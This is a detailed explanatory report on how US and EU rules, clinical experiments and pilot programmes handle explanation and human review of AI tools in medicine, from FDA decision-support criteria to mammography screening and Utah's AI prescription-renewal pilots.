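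All but the last of these requests are for information about the patient the clinician is seeing, whereas developers' documentation mostly describes the model. The 31 facts include who built the tool, who paid for it, what data it learned from and how its developers will maintain it. A clinician might agree that all of this should be available and still have no reason to read it during a consultation.

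In October 2026, ONC, the US federal office for health information technology, decided to drop the documentation requirement, partly because few clinicians apparently used the information. According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026), ONC relied on reports from developers that most clinical users did not engage with it. Developers paid for compliance, so they had a financial interest in ending the requirement. Their reports are still believable, because opening the documentation takes time and rarely helps with the next patient.

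Clinicians' stated preferences poorly predict which explanations they will use, and neither preference nor use shows which explanations improve their decisions. Buçinca's participants disliked the designs that best protected them from following wrong AI advice, and Levy's felt that suggestions helped them even though they missed more. A hospital that chose explanations by survey could end up with ones that its staff like but either never open or follow into error.

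### When US law treats software as a medical device

Regulators have to decide what information is enough without being able to watch each clinician use it. In the United States, software that helps to diagnose or treat disease is normally a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require its developer to get clearance or approval before selling it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision support software that meets all of four criteria:

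1. It is not meant to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a signal or pattern from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It is meant to display, analyse or print medical information, either about a patient or from sources such as studies and guidelines.
3. It is meant to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
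4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets these criteria. The guidance is not binding, and developers can satisfy the law in other ways.

Under the first criterion, software that analyses medical images is a device however well it explains its output. This includes the chest X-ray, mammography and skin-lesion tools used in most of the experiments on heatmaps. Software that analyses the radiologist's written report can still qualify for the exemption. For example, a program that suggests pneumonia from the 82-year-old's X-ray is a device, but one that suggests it from the radiologist's description of that X-ray may not be.

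The criterion does not depend on how easy an output is to check. Software that draws a box around a possible polyp is a device, even though an endoscopist can judge the box at a glance. A recommendation based on a dozen entries in the record can be exempt, though it may be much harder to verify.

The FDA treats repeated measurements similarly. A single blood glucose result counts as medical information, but readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern, and software that analyses them is a device. The FDA accepts that the two lie on a continuum and gives examples instead of a cut-off. Software that reads a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry can be exempt, while software that looks for deterioration in hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings cannot.

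### What the fourth criterion asks a tool to show

The FDA recommends four kinds of information, and one of its examples of software that falls short illustrates them. This software reads a patient's record, including the written report of her latest mammogram, and lists follow-up options. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites.

| What the software or its labelling should provide | What the mammogram software provides |
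|---|---|
| Its purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for | All of these |
| The inputs it needs, how to obtain them, why they are relevant and how good the data must be | Too little for the clinician to know what it takes from the record or the radiologist's report |
| A plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of validation | The number of cases and sites and a summary of performance, but not how cases were spread across sites, breast density or ethnicity, or whether the test data were independent of the training data |
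| Relevant facts about this patient, including what is unknown, such as missing or corrupted inputs | Its recommendations, with nothing on the main variables behind them |

The FDA concludes that the software is a device because a clinician could not independently review its recommendations. The example shows that a large training set and a clear statement of purpose are not enough.

One tool that passes lists treatments for kidney failure. It identifies the guidelines it applies, shows how the patient matches their criteria and indicates whether any expected information was missing from the record. Another uses age and daily step count to suggest follow-up for people with chronic lung disease. It compares the patient with similar people in its database and points out limitations, such as days without step data. A doctor who saw that half the days were missing would know not to rely much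 on a low average.

These recommendations cover most of what the doctor needs to check the antibiotic: the inputs, whether the tool fits the patient and, less fully, the reasoning. They do not call for developers to state what would change the answer. To avoid information overload, the guidance recommends that developers put the facts most relevant to the decision first and make further detail available.

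The hardest part of the guidance for a language model to meet is that clinicians should be able to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient. Software that matches a patient to a guideline can display each match, but an LLM's written reasons may not describe how it reached its answer, even if every reason is true. A developer might reply that the law calls for the basis of the recommendation, and that good evidence with accurate citations is such a basis whatever happened inside the model. This reading seems fair because a doctor can use the evidence to check the drug. But none of the FDA's three worked examples of software that meets the criterion involves an LLM, so it is uncertain whether the agency would agree.

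### How automation and time affect the judgement

Information that lets a clinician review an output in a clinic may be useless in an emergency, so the FDA also considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is. Its reason is automation bias, which it expects to increase when people have no time to consider other information. The agency does not accept that software meant for critical, time-sensitive decisions meets the fourth criterion.

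Two versions of one tool show the effect. The original predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and BNP, a blood test that can indicate strain on the heart. The FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against this version. The other version works the same way but predicts an event within the next 24 hours. It remains under FDA oversight because it fails the fourth criterion, according to *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials (Faruq and Deoras, 2026).

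Both versions could display the same explanation. With the long-term prediction, the doctor has time to repeat the blood pressure reading, ask whether the patient still smokes, look up the guideline and return to the question at the next appointment. With the 24-hour prediction, the patient could have a heart attack during these checks, so the doctor will probably act on the warning first and check it later, if at all.

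The guidance does not draw a clear line between time-critical and longer-term predictions. It accepts a tool that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, but it gives no rule for a prediction that covers a week or a month. It classes software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure as time-critical without giving the period the prediction covers. Doctors may also lack time when a prediction isn't urgent. A family doctor with ten minutes for an appointment may not review a long-term prediction, yet the guidance assumes in the examples it accepts that the clinician will have "sufficient time and training".

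The FDA gives even less detail about automation. It says that it considers the level of automation but provides no scale, threshold or pair of examples that differ only in that respect. A developer who changes software from listing drugs to preparing an order with the dose filled in cannot tell from the guidance how much more information the doctor should get.

The law firm Cooley objects in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* that physicians make urgent decisions throughout their work and that the agency supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 article from an aeronautics institute. That citation is weak support, but the experiments on drug alerts and breast screening provide better evidence of the bias. Neither shows that urgency makes the bias worse, a separate claim that needs experiments under time pressure.

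### What changed from the 2022 guidance

The FDA's previous guidance, from September 2022, treated software as a device if it recommended a single diagnosis or treatment. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) explains that the agency officially keeps this position but will not enforce device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Such software is still legally a device, so the FDA could resume enforcement without a change in the law.

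One of the FDA's examples is very close to the antibiotic tool. The software in that example recommends a specific approved antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. But for many infections several drugs would be acceptable, and ranking them takes a value judgement. The National Law Review article points out that the guidance does not explain how the FDA will judge whether an option is the only appropriate one. The doctor can't easily judge this either, because a screen showing one drug looks the same whether or not the software rejected a reasonable alternative.

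The 2022 guidance also ruled out time-critical software under the third criterion, which concerns the kind of recommendation. The new version rules it out under the fourth. Software must meet all four criteria, so it is ruled out either way, but the move fits the new enforcement policy. The FDA is willing to overlook a single recommendation that fails only the third criterion. A tool for urgent decisions now fails the fourth as well, so the policy doesn't cover it.

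The remaining change is that developers may now summarise their general approach, for example by describing the logic. The FDA previously recommended that they describe the "algorithm logic or methods". The change is realistic for a neural network, whose millions of numbers would mean nothing to a doctor. But it makes the other information more important, because knowing only that a tool uses machine learning would not help a clinician with a particular patient.

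### Transparency, oversight and explanation in the EU

Under US law, whether clinicians can review software's outputs helps determine whether it can avoid device regulation. The EU's AI Act instead requires that the outputs of systems it classes as high-risk be reviewable. These systems include AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the device needs assessment by an outside body. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs this assessment. Three of the Act's articles concern what people learn about an output.

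| Provision | What it requires | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13, transparency | Developers must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks, input data and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups, and that help users interpret its output | The hospital and its staff |
| Article 14, human oversight | Developers must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop it | The clinician |
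| Article 86, explanation | Whoever makes certain significant decisions with the system's help must, on request, explain its role and the main elements of the decision | The patient |

Article 13 requires much the same information as the FDA's fourth criterion. Article 14 also resembles the FDA's approach, because it requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. But it goes further by covering what the clinician can do as well as what she can read. For example, a doctor who disagrees with an automatic antibiotic order must be able to cancel it. Another article requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

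Article 86, the right to explanation of individual decision-making, applies only to uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The list includes systems that triage emergency patients but not medical devices in general, so if mammogram software missed a patient's cancer, the patient usually could not rely on Article 86. The explanation also goes to the patient after the decision, so it gives clinicians no information for reviewing an output.

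Hospitals will have to wait for most of this. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for medical devices. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) confirms that the full high-risk framework will apply directly to medical devices. Article 86, which contains the right to an explanation, was not postponed, but the definition of a high-risk system was, so the right will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

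Systems already on the market before the date the Act applies to them are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though separate terms apply to those meant for public authorities. In 2030, a hospital could therefore still be using an image reader whose developer has never had to comply with Articles 13 and 14. The software would still have to meet the EU's existing medical device rules.

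### US rules for predictive tools in health records

The 31 facts in US health records come from a different regulator, ONC. Its *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) is the latest set of rules for a programme that certifies health-record software. The programme is voluntary, but in practice most hospitals need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments. In 2024, 99% of hospitals reported having it.

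In early December 2026, the requirement to provide the 31 facts, known as source attributes, is still in force. The new rule removes it on 28 December, along with developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). The law firm Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that ONC justified the proposal by citing a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. ONC also argued that compliance discouraged investment and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and for federal rules against discrimination.

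TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirement. Other hospitals and clinicians objected that the change would leave them to vet AI themselves, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in a later rule.

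Nonalgorithmic reports a better reply from the public comments, which is that the source attributes were never mainly for busy clinicians. A hospital's purchasing, governance and safety teams could use them to choose a tool and later compare its performance with the developer's claims. This matters because some faults can't be seen in individual cases, such as those in the Epic Sepsis Model and in the algorithm that used health spending as a stand-in for illness. A committee might find them by asking what a model predicts and how well.

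To be exempt from device regulation, a tool must let clinicians review its basis, so the post goes too far when it says that the rules against discrimination are now the only federal minimum for tools outside FDA review. The information the FDA recommends providing for this purpose overlaps heavily with the source attributes. But developers initially decide for themselves whether their software is exempt, and they can do so without giving hospitals a standard document to compare. The FDA's list also omits some of what committees could learn from the source attributes, including who funded a tool and how its developer plans to monitor it. From 28 December, hospitals that want this information will have to require it in their contracts, which a large hospital system can do more easily than a small rural hospital.

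### Whether anyone does the review

These rules regulate whether clinicians can review an output, not whether they do. The fourth criterion of the Cures Act depends on what the software is intended to enable. The FDA says only that developers may "in some cases" need to test whether their design works for users. The EU's Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system, but it doesn't specify how many errors they should catch. Even if a developer provided every item on the FDA's list and a hospital appointed a well-trained doctor to oversee the tool, the doctor could accept each recommendation without reading it. This is a realistic worry, since developers supplied the source attributes for almost two years and few clinicians seem to have looked at them.

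The rules are defensible because a developer controls what the software displays but not how many patients a doctor has to see. Regulators would also struggle to set a standard for how much checking is enough, because that depends on how often the tool is wrong and how much harm its errors do. Doctors can't review an output without the information, so requiring it is a sensible minimum, even if it doesn't guarantee that they will do so carefully.

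These points explain why a regulator might not measure review in every hospital, but it could still ask for a test before a developer claims that clinicians can review its tool. The developer of the antibiotic software could give 50 doctors a set of invented patients, some with an outdated kidney test, a missing allergy record or a condition the tool was never meant for. If most doctors signed the orders for those patients anyway, the information would not be enabling review, however complete it was. Doctors would probably catch more problems in written cases than in practice, because they would have more time and might suspect a trick, so a failure would be more informative than a pass.

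Hospitals can also measure how clinicians review outputs in live use. Nonalgorithmic advises them to record which alerts clinicians override, which outputs they reverse and how long each review takes. Its example is a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether the programme will pay for a treatment. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests and clinician review raised the figure to 84%, so reviewers reversed more than half of the cases that the AI had not approved.

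Those decisions were about payment. The figures show that the reviewers were not simply agreeing with the software, but not whether they were right. For an antibiotic tool, a median of two seconds between the recommendation and the signature would suggest that doctors were simply agreeing with it. A longer median would be weaker evidence that they were reviewing the recommendations, because they might have been doing something else in that time.

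## Urgent decisions and tools that act without review

An AI tool's explanation protects the patient only if someone reads it, checks it against the patient's condition and can still change the decision. In an emergency there may be no time to check it, and when software acts without review, nobody reads the explanation until afterwards.

A high volume of outputs causes the same problem more slowly. Suppose a radiologist is responsible for 400 outputs in an eight-hour shift and the software is wrong on 2% of them. She has 72 seconds for each output if she does nothing else. Checking each explanation for 30 seconds would take 3 hours and 20 minutes, and she would read 50 explanations for every error among them. After enough checks that find no error, she may well conclude that checking is pointless. Karraz and Shahin suspect that time pressure also makes clinicians more likely to take the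 absence of an alert as reassurance.

### Triage against the clock

Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023) tested explanations under a time limit in *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*. They gave 32 anaesthesia and intensive care doctors in Vienna four hours to judge 59 critically ill patients from paper records, and told the doctors that the pandemic had left intensive care short of resources. For each patient, the doctor estimated the chance of survival with intensive care, saw the software's estimate, made a second estimate, and then chose between intensive care and palliative care.

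The doctors believed they were using two AI systems, but both showed the same estimate. The researchers had set this estimate in advance and chose at random which system appeared for each patient. One system also displayed a chart of the factors that had supposedly influenced the estimate most, but the chart's values were random and some of the factors were fictional.

The study measured how far each doctor moved towards the advice:

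weight on advice = (first estimate − second estimate) ÷ (first estimate − software's estimate)

A doctor who first estimates 60%, sees the tool's estimate of 40% and changes to 53% has moved 7 of the 20 points, a weight of 0.35. The median weight was 0.31 with the explanation and 0.35 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors kept their first estimate in 30% of cases, and in the rest they typically moved about halfway to the tool's estimate.

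At least eight months later, the researchers asked the doctors how much they had trusted each system. Those who remembered gave the system that offered explanations a median trust rating of 7 out of 10 and the other system a 4. The invented explanation seems to have left a good impression without making doctors follow the advice more closely.

The advice shifted survival estimates by a median of only 4 percentage points, but this could matter a great deal to a borderline patient. In the study's statistical model, each extra point multiplied the odds of admission to intensive care by 1.16. For a patient with an even chance of admission, 4 more points would raise that chance to about 64%.

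The experiment has serious limits. It measured how far doctors changed their judgments, not whether those changes were in the right direction, so it can't distinguish over-reliance from sensible use of advice. Showing doctors a chart of random values reveals little about how an accurate explanation would affect them, and some doctors questioned the factors the chart listed. The time pressure was fairly mild, since the typical doctor spent about three minutes per patient and finished an hour early. Without a comparison group that had unlimited time, the experiment can't show whether time pressure affected the result. Doctors sped up from a median of 198 seconds on the first patient to 152 on the last, but they gave the advice no more weight as they went on.

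Emergency calls are a closer example of decisions made in seconds. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes software in Copenhagen that listened to calls and alerted the dispatcher to a likely cardiac arrest, without giving reasons. On recorded calls, it detected more arrests than dispatchers had, and faster. In a randomised trial on live calls, however, dispatchers who received the alerts did not identify significantly more arrests than those without them.

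Hildt suggests that dispatchers may have neglected the alerts partly because they could not tell whether an alert was right. This is possible, but they would have had to read any explanation while questioning a frightened caller. The software also gave a relatively high number of false alerts, so an explanation that only made dispatchers follow more alerts would have sent ambulances to people who did not need them. Dispatchers might benefit more from training beforehand on how often the alerts are right and what kinds of calls set off false ones.

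### Safeguards that do not need a reader for every case

If nobody can check every output, a hospital has to check the tool before switching it on, restrict what it handles, or review a few cases and the overall totals, though each method has gaps.

| Safeguard | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | A tool that is often wrong on patients like the hospital's own | Rare errors, and anything that changes after the test |
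| Limits on which patients qualify | Patients on whom nobody has tested the tool, or for whom an error would be especially dangerous | Patients whose records wrongly make them look eligible |
| Referral of uncertain cases to a clinician | Errors that come with a doubtful score | Errors that come with a confident score |
| Sampling and audit | Faults common enough to turn up in the sample | Rare faults, and those that the auditor also overlooks |
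| Monitoring for drift | Changes over time in scores, decisions or outcomes | A fault that was there from the first day |

Drift is a change in a tool's performance after launch, often because the patients, the equipment or medical practice has changed. Suppose software normally flags 8% of a hospital's chest X-rays, and the figure drops to 3% in the month after the hospital buys a new machine. Something has probably gone wrong. Counting flags gives a warning within weeks, whereas comparing predictions with outcomes can take months or years. But a steady count is only weak evidence that the software still works, because it could be flagging the same number of patients but choosing the wrong ones.

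### A referral rule with two thresholds

Referral of uncertain cases is the safeguard that most directly divides work between software and clinicians. In an invented screening programme, 10,000 people take a test, and 100 of them have the disease. The rule works as follows:

1. The software gives each person a score from 0 to 100.
2. If the score is below 10, the software clears the person and no clinician looks at the test.
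3. If the score is above 90, the software books further tests.
4. If the score is between 10 and 90, a clinician reads the test and decides.

The table compares this rule with a clinician who reads all 10,000 tests.

| Score | People | With the disease | Missed by clinician alone | Missed under the rule | Needless further tests, clinician alone | Needless further tests, rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
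| Below 10 | 7,000 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 140 | 0 |
| 10 to 90 | 2,900 | 46 | 9 | 9 | 290 | 290 |
| Above 90 | 100 | 50 | 4 | 0 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 10,000 | 100 | 15 | 13 | 460 | 340 |

The clinician reads 2,900 tests instead of 10,000, or 71% fewer, and the programme misses two fewer people. The middle row is the same in both designs because she decides those cases either way, so any change in accuracy comes from the cases the software handles alone. The software misses two people with low scores whom she would have caught, but catches four with high scores whom she would have missed.

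Suppose the programme raises the lower threshold to 20. The software then handles another 1,500 people, six of whom have the disease, and the clinician would have caught four of them. She now reads only 1,400 tests, but the programme misses 17 people with the disease, two more than if she had read every test. Before the tool goes live, somebody has to decide whether 1,500 fewer readings are worth four more missed cases.

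*Prospective Multi-Site Validation of AI to Detect Tuberculosis and Chest X-Ray Abnormalities* shows that how a tuberculosis model compares with radiologists depends on its threshold. When the threshold was set for high sensitivity, the model caught more disease than radiologists but raised more false alarms. At a more balanced threshold, it was no worse than 10 highly experienced radiologists at catching disease or avoiding false alarms.

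The invented example assumes that the clinician reads the middle group as well as she did when easy cases were mixed in with the hard ones. If reading only doubtful tests all day tires her and she misses three more of the 46, the programme misses 16 people and the gain disappears. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) aims to account for fatigue in the referral rule.

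Errors among the people the software clears are also hard to find. If an auditor rechecked a random 700 of the 7,000, the sample would include none of the four people with the disease about two times in three. The programme would learn about most of them only when they became ill.

### Learning when to refer

Fixed thresholds refer a case because the software is unsure. Learned deferral, a method in which software learns from past cases which ones to hand over, also considers how well the clinician is likely to do. The computer scientists Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag analysed the ideal rule in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020). If all errors are equally bad, the software should refer a case when

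probability that the clinician is right on this case > probability that the software is right on this case.

To learn when to refer a case to a clinician, the software needs past cases with both the true answer and the clinician's answer. Training penalises it for its own errors on the cases it keeps and for the clinician's errors on the cases it refers. If it is 80% likely to be right about a scan but clinicians are right on 90% of similar scans, it should refer the scan, even though it is fairly confident. If a scan is blurred and the software is 60% likely to be right and clinicians 55%, it should keep the case. Neither of those last two figures is good enough in medicine, so a sensible rule would include a third option, such as repeating the scan.

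The rule also depends on which clinicians supplied the past answers. If specialists supplied them but the hospital now sends the cases to junior doctors, the software will refer some cases to doctors who are less likely to get them right than it is.

CoDoC, which Dvijotham and colleagues published in 2023, adapts the idea to existing diagnostic tools. It uses a tool's past confidence scores, clinicians' opinions and true diagnoses to learn the score ranges in which cases should be referred to a clinician. On stored British mammograms, it cut false alarms by 25% compared with the usual two readers, without missing more cancers, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%.

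*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* applied a similar division of work to liver scarring. Radiologists were better than the model at diagnosing cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, but worse at diagnosing early scarring. The combined system reduced the number of cases that needed a radiologist by 73.7% to 92.0%.

There is less evidence from live care than these figures suggest. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) notes that researchers had proved theoretical guarantees for a two-stage form of the method but had not demonstrated it on real medical images that human readers had also assessed. The paper adds AI guidance to the deferral decision, but a clinician who sees that guidance no longer judges the difficult cases independently. It is also unclear how often learned rules outperform simple thresholds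 on a calibrated confidence score, a question that *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) examines.

### Mammography: fewer readings, but none skipped

The MASAI trial in Sweden is the best test of a referral rule in routine care. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also highlighted suspicious findings, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized trial shows AI-supported mammography improves sensitivity*.

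*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the final results. The main outcome was interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
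| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had 0.88 times as many interval cancers as the control group (uncertainty range 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more, so by that standard the trial showed that screening with AI was not meaningfully worse. It did not prove the 12% reduction in AusDoc's headline, because the range includes an increase. The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant.

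Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the AI also reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%. This is about what the rule should produce. If a tenth of mammograms score 10, 100 women need 110 readings instead of 200, or 45% fewer.

The result is strong evidence for letting software decide how much human attention a mammogram gets, but it is not evidence for letting software clear women by itself, because a radiologist read every examination. The trial tested the scores and the highlighting together, so it does not show how much the highlighting contributed.

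The highlighted area is the explanation the radiologist gets. Responsibility for a missed cancer presumably still lies with the radiologists and the screening service, but a radiologist who reads alone no longer has a colleague to catch her mistakes.

### Eye tests without a specialist

In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which tests for diabetic eye disease and was the first device that could return a screening result without a clinician also interpreting the image. Staff at a family doctor's clinic photograph the patient's retinas, and the software advises either referral to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no result.

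*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff et al., 2018) tested the system on 900 people with diabetes at ten US sites. The system's sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%. In a clinic where 200 of 1,000 patients had retinopathy, it would catch about 174 of them, miss 26 and refer 74 people without it. About 3.5% of the patients it cleared would have retinopathy.

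The design makes those errors easier to tolerate. The disease usually progresses slowly, so the software has another chance to find it at the next yearly test. A specialist examines everyone who tests positive and corrects the false alarms. The authorisation also covered only adults without an existing diagnosis of diabetic eye disease. The same error rate would be much harder to accept in software that cleared people with chest pain.

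The clinic receives a result and an instruction, but no explanation of the individual case. The family doctor may not be able to interpret a retinal photograph, so a heatmap would give her little to check. Abràmoff, who founded the company behind the device, has argued that developers of autonomous tools should be liable for the tools' errors, and the company carries malpractice insurance. Developer liability makes sense because the doctor uses the tool for a judgement she can't make herself.

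### Prescriptions in Utah

In January 2026, Utah launched a pilot in which software from Doctronic renews prescriptions for long-term conditions. The Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal law do not technically allow this, but that Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes how the software handles prescription renewals. The patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle. The software checks a prescription database for a newer prescription, then asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs, recent illness and any monitoring tests. It either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the request to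 a physician. It cannot start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

A second pilot began in October. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes an app from Nolla Health that analyses photographs of a patient's face and can prescribe any of eight topical acne treatments, including to people who have never had them. Both pilots reduce human review in stages.

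| Physician's review | Doctronic renewals | Nolla acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Every prescription, before it goes to the pharmacy | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Every prescription, afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| A monthly sample | 5% to 10% | At least 10% |

Doctronic was still in the first stage in August, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, and Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported in October that a doctor still had to approve every renewal. The published results therefore describe software whose renewals were reviewed by a doctor. Some early coverage gave the impression that doctors had already left the process, such as Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, which described renewals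 "without physician involvement".

The evidence before launch was weak. Doctronic's proposal cites a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the software's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Those patients had new complaints, but renewing a heart drug for someone who feels well requires different skills, such as noticing that a blood test is overdue.

In the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of them found the renewal appropriate. Physicians judged 31% of the software's clinical referrals overly cautious.

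The 97% figure is biased in the software's favor. A second physician reviewed the disagreements but apparently not the agreements, so this could only raise the score. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and were checking a recommendation the software had already made, the situation in which automation bias occurs. Even if the figure is taken at face value, neither physician accepted about 3% of the recommendations, or roughly 22 for every 1,000 requests. In the next stage, similar renewals would reach the pharmacy before any physician saw them.

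Not all of these renewals would be dangerous, since a physician may only have wanted another question answered. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, records no serious safety incidents and rates the reported disagreements as "minor-to-moderate" risk at worst. It also reports that outside testers found vulnerabilities when they tried to misuse the system, and that the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

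Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more requests in response to the overly cautious referrals. Moving the threshold this way would save physicians' time, but agreement rates measured before the change would no longer apply to the software, so the company should have to repeat at least part of the first stage.

The planned reviews could miss a rare but dangerous error. If physicians found no such errors in the first 250 patients, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.2%. After 1,250 patients without one, it could still be as high as about 0.24%. Suppose the software then renews 2,000 prescriptions a month and makes a dangerous error once in every 1,000. Reviewing a 5% sample would have about a 10% chance of catching such an error in a given month, and reviewing a 10% sample about an 18% chance. Over a year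 of 10% samples, the chance of catching at least one would reach 91%, but by then about 24 dangerous renewals would have gone out.

A better audit would sample riskier drugs more heavily, because physicians learn little from reviewing vitamin prescriptions. Doctronic's original list of 192 drugs included vitamin E, but also the blood thinner apixaban and flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms and can also cause them.

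### Who answers for a wrong renewal

Responsibility in the Doctronic pilot is less clear than with the eye test. The agreement makes the company fully responsible for monitoring and operating the software, and preserves the right of anyone harmed to seek legal remedies. It also protects physicians from professional discipline merely for being named as the prescriber on a renewal that the software authorised, so the named prescriber may have made no decision about the renewal.

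Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, later listed an independent evaluation and changes to the terms "to clarify liability" among the state's improvements. The company says it has malpractice insurance for the AI. But the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not yet settled whether such a company is responsible in the way a prescribing doctor would be.

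Patients, pharmacists and the state all receive information about the software, but it differs from what a reviewing doctor would need. Before they start, patients learn that they are dealing with AI, how the company will use their data and where to complain. They can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists see that a renewal came from AI and can refer it to a physician. The state receives monthly figures and redacted examples. The software also logs every decision point so that an investigator can trace what happened. None of this requires anyone to read the reasons for a particular renewal before the patient takes the drug.

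The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards and urged the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused, mainly because a physician was reviewing every decision. That was a fair reason at the time, but it does not justify the later stages, which will need their own evidence.

### Does more automation demand more explanation?

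Some argue that the more software decides, the more it should explain. Hildt summarises the main reasons. People can't make an informed choice about an output if they know nothing about how it was produced, and explanations may expose bias and help establish who is responsible when something goes wrong. If a machine has replaced the doctor's judgement, it seems wrong to hold it to a lower standard than the doctor.

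Doctors have long used treatments such as lithium without knowing how they work, because trials showed that they worked. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that software should be held to the same standard, and that requiring explanations could harm patients if it makes the software less accurate. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam add in *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that current explanation methods cannot reliably justify an individual decision. They recommend thorough validation instead, and see explanations as more useful for developers and auditors studying a model's overall behaviour.

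The experiments mostly support sceptics' doubts that heatmaps and written reasons help people find errors in single cases, and a clinician who has only seconds to decide is unlikely to do better than the participants did. But an engineer who looks at a thousand heatmaps might notice that the model keeps using a hospital's marker in the corner of the image, which a doctor who sees one heatmap could easily miss.

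Validation tests a model only against the outcome that someone chose. The algorithm that used health spending as a stand-in for illness could have passed a test of how well it predicted spending. Relying on validation is therefore unsafe unless someone also checks that the model predicts the right outcome.

London's comparison with drugs also works less well for software after launch. Lithium is the same substance in every hospital, whereas a model's accuracy can change with a new scanner or a different group of patients. Doctors monitor even lithium, measuring its level in the blood and watching for side effects. Software therefore needs continued monitoring after a trial, and someone with the authority to switch it off.

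Accountability and consent require other kinds of information. After a harmful renewal, an investigator would want to know what the patient answered, which records the software received, which version was running and what rule it applied. An LLM's written reasons would be a poor substitute because they may not reflect how it reached its decision. A patient deciding whether to use the service needs to know that software will make the decision, how often it is wrong and how to reach a doctor, none of which she would learn from a ranked list of the features that most influenced her result.

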